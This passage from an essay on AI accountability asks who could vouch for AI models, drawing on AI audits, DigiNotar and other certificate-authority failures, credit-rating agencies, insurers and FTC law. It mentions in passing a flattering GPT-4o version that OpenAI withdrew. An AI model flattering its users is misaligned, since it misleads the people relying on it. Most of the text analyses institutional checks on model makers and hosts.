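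METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asks donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. Donors are a better source of money than the company under review, but their priorities can change and may not include hospitals that want a test of discharge letters.

### Three remedies and too few auditors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a clearinghouse for AI audits. The version closest to the Gujarat reform would collect fees from the companies and choose the auditors, so no auditor would have to please a client to get the next job. But random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. If only three firms were qualified to audit six developers, each firm would learn the secrets of two competing developers, and the developers would object with some reason. Whoever ran the clearinghouse would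 also decide which auditors got work.

The British government puts more weight on the auditors' skills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification. Certification applies to people, while accreditation means that a recognised body has checked a firm's competence. Either would help a hospital that can't judge an auditor's methods. But accreditation needs agreed standards, which don't exist yet for some risks. Gujarat also shows that competent auditors can file false reports if their clients want them, so certificates would have to come with rules about who chooses and pays the auditors.

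The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, focuses on describing audits accurately. Its *Assessing AI* (2025) sorts assessments by how broad their question is and how independent the assessor is from the company. METR's work at Anthropic would count as fairly independent financially, but less so in access and publication. A hospital would learn more from such a description than from the words "independently audited". But unless customers paid attention, companies could keep buying weak audits and describe them accurately.

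All three remedies face a shortage of qualified people. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks) to study one main question at one company. Doing the same at all six signatories of the accord would take around 165 person-weeks, or a little over three full-time staff for a year. That is affordable, but few people understand the most advanced models well enough to catch a misleading statistic, and developers want to hire them too, as the job offer to METR's team member shows. Stricter independence rules would shrink the pool further, at least at first, and high accreditation fees could keep new auditors out.

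Some of the work doesn't require these specialists. Ordinary testing firms can check endpoints with published methods, and software can compare the hashes. This would leave the few experts free for the questions that need judgement.

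## Which institution could take the publisher's role

Somebody still has to hire those testing firms, publish the hashes and pay when a claim turns out to be false. A publisher did similar work partly because a bad list would drive readers away. Fear of losing customers can also keep a seller of AI models honest, but only under certain conditions.

### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found that when no court can force a firm to keep its promises, it will keep them only if the profits it expects from future sales are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. A firm that only just covers its costs will therefore cheat, even if every customer hears about it soon afterwards, because it has no future profits to lose.

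Customers of an AI host may never hear about a substitution, so the chance of detection matters as well. Suppose a host earns a margin *m* of $10,000 a month and could save a further *s* of $30,000 by serving a cheaper model. It discounts the future at a rate *r* of 1 per cent a month, so $101 next month is worth $100 to it today. Each month there is a chance *d* that someone catches a cheating host, which then loses all its business. The host can compare its two options like this:

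1. Honest business is worth *m*/*r*, which is $1 million.
2. Cheating is worth (*m* + *s*)/(*r* + *d*), because the monthly income is higher but may stop at any time.
3. Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *r* × *s*/*m*.

With these numbers, *d* has to be at least 3 per cent. If it were 1 per cent, cheating would be worth $2 million, twice as much as honesty.

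A 3 per cent chance is easy to reach. A statistical test that catches 70 per cent of cheats would be more than enough if somebody ran it once a year on an unpredictable date. It is harder to ensure that a host caught cheating loses all its business. If the host lost only a tenth of its customers and served the right model from then on, the required chance, *d*, would be 30 per cent.

Reputation is a much weaker restraint on a reseller that may not last. If it has a further 20 per cent chance of closing each month for other reasons, its honest business is worth only about $48,000. The rate in the formula rises from 1 to 21 per cent, so *d* has to reach 63 per cent, which no tester is likely to manage. This figure assumes that closing and getting caught never happen in the same month. If they are independent, it is 79 per cent. Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheat cannot return under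 a new name, but most of the unofficial resellers in the published audit were run by people who never properly identified themselves.

A very low price is a bad sign for the same reason. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers have to pay more than the cost of production so that the seller has something to lose. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals. If competition cut the host's margin to $1,000 while the saving from substitution stayed at $30,000, *d* would have to rise from 3 to 30 per cent. Money spent on building a reputation is a better guarantee of the host's honesty than its expensive processors, which are a weak one because it can rent them to someone else after its customers leave.

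### DigiNotar

Web browsers already depend on companies to vouch for websites. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that it has reached the bank. A certificate authority provides this by signing a certificate that links the site's name to a public key. Browser makers decide which authorities to accept. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, they had accepted several hundred by 2014, any of which could vouch for any site.

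DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified its services under a European standard in November 2010. In June 2011, an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers. *Black Tulip* (2012), the investigation report by the security company Fox-IT, describes what followed. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's automatic check of certificates against its office records was out of order until 19 July. DigiNotar then revoked the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the break-in.

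DigiNotar had missed a false certificate that covered Google's addresses. In August somebody used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. One of them noticed on 28 August because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not establish the full number because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which the company kept on the same servers as its certificate software.

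The Dutch government and the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the user's warning. This is about as close as a real case comes to the total loss in the calculation above. The loss of trust also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. According to Laurie, the Dutch temporarily could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically, because those services relied on DigiNotar's certificates.

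Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why the maker of the Firefox browser removed the certificate authority DigiNotar for good. DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own site. Earlier that year, Mozilla had kept another authority, Comodo, which had also issued false certificates but reported them immediately. Some readers thought this too lenient. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* gives them some support, since it traces Comodo's failures in both 2008 and 2011 to letting resellers check who owned a site.

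Mozilla's distinction between making an error and concealing one still seems right. If a single mistake can end a company's business, it has a strong reason to hide its mistakes, and nobody can then issue corrections. A body that vouches for models should lose more for concealing an error than for making one.

### Logs and the people who read them

After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs where site owners can spot false certificates. A log's operator can add entries but can't secretly change old ones, because a single hash summarises the whole list. The log gives each certificate a signed timestamp, which browsers check for. According to the project's website, Chrome requires logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple for those issued after 15 October that year. These requirements came about seven years after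 DigiNotar.

In 2015 Google's monitoring software found a certificate for google.com in the logs that Google had not authorised. Symantec, a security company much larger than DigiNotar, had issued it as a test, along with more than 100 others for 76 domains. Investigators later found further faults, and all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. SSLMate sells log monitoring, so it has an interest in such stories, but the logs are public.

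A log is useful only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs one of the logs and a service that warns customers about such certificates, but it acknowledged in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it had missed all 12. Its alerts did not work for numerical addresses, and its staff misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

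Browser makers enforce the system by refusing certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, after repeated failures and broken promises to improve. Certificates issued before August 2025 stayed valid, so websites had time to switch. This is a better penalty than the sudden removal of DigiNotar in 2011, but refusing certificates still gives browser makers a great deal of power. When Mozilla announced DigiNotar's removal, a reader objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner. A Mozilla employee replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

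Laurie suggested similar logs for downloadable software, and Sigstore already keeps one for signed model files. A log would help much less with hosted models, because Alder Labs can't tell from it which weights a host has loaded, whereas Cloudflare can recognise a certificate it never requested. A host's entry would need to be backed by hardware attestation. Models also have no equivalent of the browser to reject unlogged ones automatically, though a router or the software that runs models could do this.

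### Triple-A securities

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with triple-A as the top grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Investors relied on the grades because they could not examine every loan. An investigation described in a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee statement found that the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating such complex products.

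In 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to $869 billion of mortgage securities, of which 83 per cent later lost that grade, according to a public hearing statement reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. That year Moody's gave more than 30 mortgage securities a triple-A rating every working day. A downgrade doesn't prove that the original grade was dishonest, since house prices fell further than many people expected.

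The evidence of dishonesty is stronger for Standard & Poor's (S&P). In 2015 it agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P had promised investors that business relationships would not affect its ratings, but it admitted that it had considered the effect on its relationship with the companies that issued the securities when deciding when to update one of its rating models. It also kept confirming good ratings in 2007, when relevant staff knew that many of the underlying loans were in arrears.

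Rusch reports in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that the official inquiry into the crisis called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Four members of the commission dissented from its report. S&P stayed in business, and the settlement came about eight years after the events. In 2007 alone, the three largest agencies together earned more than four times the settlement amount.

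Websites also pay the authorities that certify them, yet that system has corrected itself fairly well, so who paid can't fully explain the rating agencies' failure. The larger difference is how easily others can check the result. A site's owner can recognise a false certificate the day it appears in a log, but a triple-A grade means only that losses are very unlikely, so it takes years and many defaults to show that the grade was wrong.

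Some claims about AI models are like certificates, and others are more like credit ratings. Alder Labs could safely pay someone to confirm that a model's files are its own, because anyone can repeat the check. Whether the model rarely makes dangerous mistakes is a judgement, and whoever makes that judgement should not depend on the model's maker for its next contract. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat also suggests this.

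### The candidates

Publishers selected what to publish, produced a fixed text, put a name on it, issued corrections and stood to lose if the text was bad. No candidate institution does all of this for AI models today, but several could do some of it.

The maker knows more about a model than anyone else does, including its weights, training data and failed tests. A famous maker can also lose a great deal if its paying customers stop trusting it. It can correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. But makers judge their own work, and Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 came from a different version than the one it released. A maker also can't see what other companies run under its model's name.

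A model hub's best qualification for the publisher's role is that makers and users already go there. The hub can inspect every file it stores, along with the file's history, and can put a warning on a model's page for all visitors to see. Paying customers fund the hub, while most people download for free. But hubs such as Hugging Face accept almost every upload and risk little if one is bad.

A host knows which model it is running, and customers pay it directly, but it keeps the savings if it substitutes a cheaper model. A router sees only requests and answers, but it can compare dozens of hosts and send customers elsewhere, which makes it the nearest equivalent to a browser maker. It would be a strong candidate if it didn't rely on the hosts it judges for its models. It also can't judge a model that only one host offers.

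A chipmaker can attest to what a machine has loaded, and it gains nothing if the host swaps in a different model. If someone breaks its security, it may lose sales of machines that companies buy for attestation. But its role is closer to the printer's than to the publisher's, because it can't tell whether Alder-70B is any good or whether a signed hash is the one the hospital wanted.

Auditors can look at confidential evidence and judge whether a model does what its maker says. They lose future work if people stop believing them, but they may lose it sooner if they annoy the companies that pay them or give them access. An auditor's certificate also doesn't guarantee that a company meets the standard. PricewaterhouseCoopers certified DigiNotar, but the Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, later found that DigiNotar had broken the same standard on quite a few points, according to DShield's *DigiNotar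 looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*. Some of those faults may have arisen after the certification, but a customer who relied on the certificate would not have known about them.

A public body can demand records and punish lies, and if taxes or a compulsory levy fund it, it doesn't need to please the companies it inspects. It can also require everyone to use the same identifiers. But it loses no customers when it is wrong, and it may know very little. OPTA had kept DigiNotar on its register since 2003. ACM's decision, *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, records that OPTA demanded the latest audit report on 31 August 2011, three days after the Iranian user's warning. A government that vouches for models could also refuse to vouch for ones it dislikes, as China's filing rules show.

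An insurer loses its own money when it misjudges a risk. Suppose a policy pays a hospital $1 million if the company hosting its AI model serves a different one, and the insurer puts the chance of this at 2 per cent a year. The expected cost is $20,000 a year. If $1,000 of testing halved the chance, that cost would fall by $10,000, so the insurer has good reason to pay for the testing. Customers must disclose information to get cover, and their premiums fund the insurer's checks. But insurers have few past losses to help them estimate the chance of a claim. One fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so a cautious insurer might exclude the risks that worry customers most.

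| Candidate | Who pays it | Fix the version | Answer by name | Select | Stand to lose | Correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Customers, investors | Yes, for its own files | Yes | No, it offers its own models | A lot, if well known | Yes, if it admits them |
| Hub | Paying users | Yes, for stored files | Partly | Hardly | Little | On its own pages |
| Host | Customers | Yes, with attestation | Yes, unless anonymous | Partly | Future business | Yes, if it admits them |
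| Router | Depends on hosts and customers | No | Yes | Yes, among hosts | Some business | By publishing scores |
| Chipmaker | Buyers of chips | Yes, on attested machines | For the chip only | No | Little | For faulty chips |
| Auditor | The company, donors or a pool | For the version it tested | Yes | By refusing approval | Reputation and access | Yes, if free to publish |
| Public body | Taxes or levies | By requiring hashes | Yes | If the law allows | No business | Yes, and can compel others |
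| Insurer | Policyholders | By naming a hash in the policy | Yes | By refusing cover | Its own money | Rarely |

The maker comes closest to filling the publisher's role for models that it serves itself. For open-weight models that other companies host, a router working with independent testers would do better, because it can compare hosts and send their customers elsewhere.

### Suing over a false name

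The law can punish sellers who don't care about their reputation. In a survey of ways to enforce contracts, MacLeod finds that repeat business works very differently from one product to another, and that better law can often improve the outcome.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive. A host that advertised Alder-70B at 16 bits and served a different model would very probably break this rule, even if the cause was a configuration error. An undisclosed 8-bit copy is less clear, because the host could argue that the name doesn't specify a number of bits and that customers would not notice the difference. A claim sheet in the contract would greatly weaken that argument.

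The FTC has acted on false claims about AI, though its best-known cases are not about substitution. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming to have trained its face-recognition software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when it scored 53 per cent in a test on general text. On a claim sheet, these would be false entries for origin and properties. Both companies accepted orders to stop making unsupported claims, and neither had to pay a fine.

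In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not use its usual court procedure to recover customers' money. The FTC can still seek fines from a company that breaks one of its orders. Private customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let them do so. States can also pursue the organization that vouches for a product, as they did before settling with the credit rating agency S&P. They alleged, among other things, that S&P had lied about its independence, and an auditor that did the same could face a similar claim.

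A hospital may still find that suing isn't worth it. Rogerson (1981) points out that a contract can be enforceable in law but not in practice, because a lawsuit costs more than the customer would recover. If the hospital pays its host $2,000 a month and the substitute is worth half as much, a year of cheating costs the hospital $12,000, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawyer's time. The contract could instead set a fixed refund for each month in which the host fails an agreed test, so that the hospital wouldn't have to prove its loss.

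Fines can in principle make up for a weak reputation. With a fine of *F*, the earlier condition becomes *d* ≥ *s*/(*V* + *F*), where *V* is the value of the honest business. The reseller that might close at any time had a *V* of about $48,000, so with a 3 per cent chance of detection, it would take a fine of about $950,000 to keep it honest. A business of that size probably couldn't pay, and a regulator would first have to find out who runs it. Liability therefore works best on established hosts, which already have the most to lose.

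### Dividing the work

The table gives strong grounds for not assigning the whole job to one body. Those who can see a fault often profit from it, and others who would punish it often don't know about it. The certificate system deals with this by splitting the work. An authority issues the certificate, independent logs record it, the site's owner looks for mistakes, and the browser maker decides whom to trust. Each can expose some of the others' failures. Splitting the work also prevents any single company or ministry from deciding which models people may use.

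The objection is that everyone may assume somebody else is checking. DigiNotar had an auditor and a regulator, and the Dutch government relied on its certificates for government services. After the break-in, the government's computer-security team told Mozilla that those certificates were safe, and Mozilla exempted them from its ban, but the government withdrew the assurance within days. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar*, which examined how the state protected its digital communication with citizens, faulted the company for negligence and the government for relying on trust where it needed regular audits and proper oversight.

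Something similar could easily happen with models. When users complained about Llama 4, Meta blamed hosts that had not yet set it up properly. When Kimi K2 failed at calling tools, the causes were partly in the host software and partly in the files Moonshot AI had published. If Alder-70B wrote a wrong dose, the host and Alder Labs could blame each other, and both might be partly right.

It is best to divide the checking but make the seller answer to the customer, much as a shop refunds the buyer of a faulty kettle and then claims from the manufacturer. The host is paid by the hospital and can confirm the files, the issuer and what it serves, so it should be liable for those three lines whoever caused the error. It can't check the training data, so it shouldn't have to guarantee the origin line. Alder Labs should answer for that line and for any test results it publishes. When the two disagree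 about a wrong dose, a tester can run Alder Labs's files on an agreed set-up with the same notes. Alder Labs has to explain the error if it keeps appearing, and the host has to explain it if it never appears.

This arrangement doesn't help people who download a model for free. They have no seller to complain to, and open-weight licences usually disclaim responsibility for how the model performs. A hospital that runs its own copy has to do the host's share of the checking itself.
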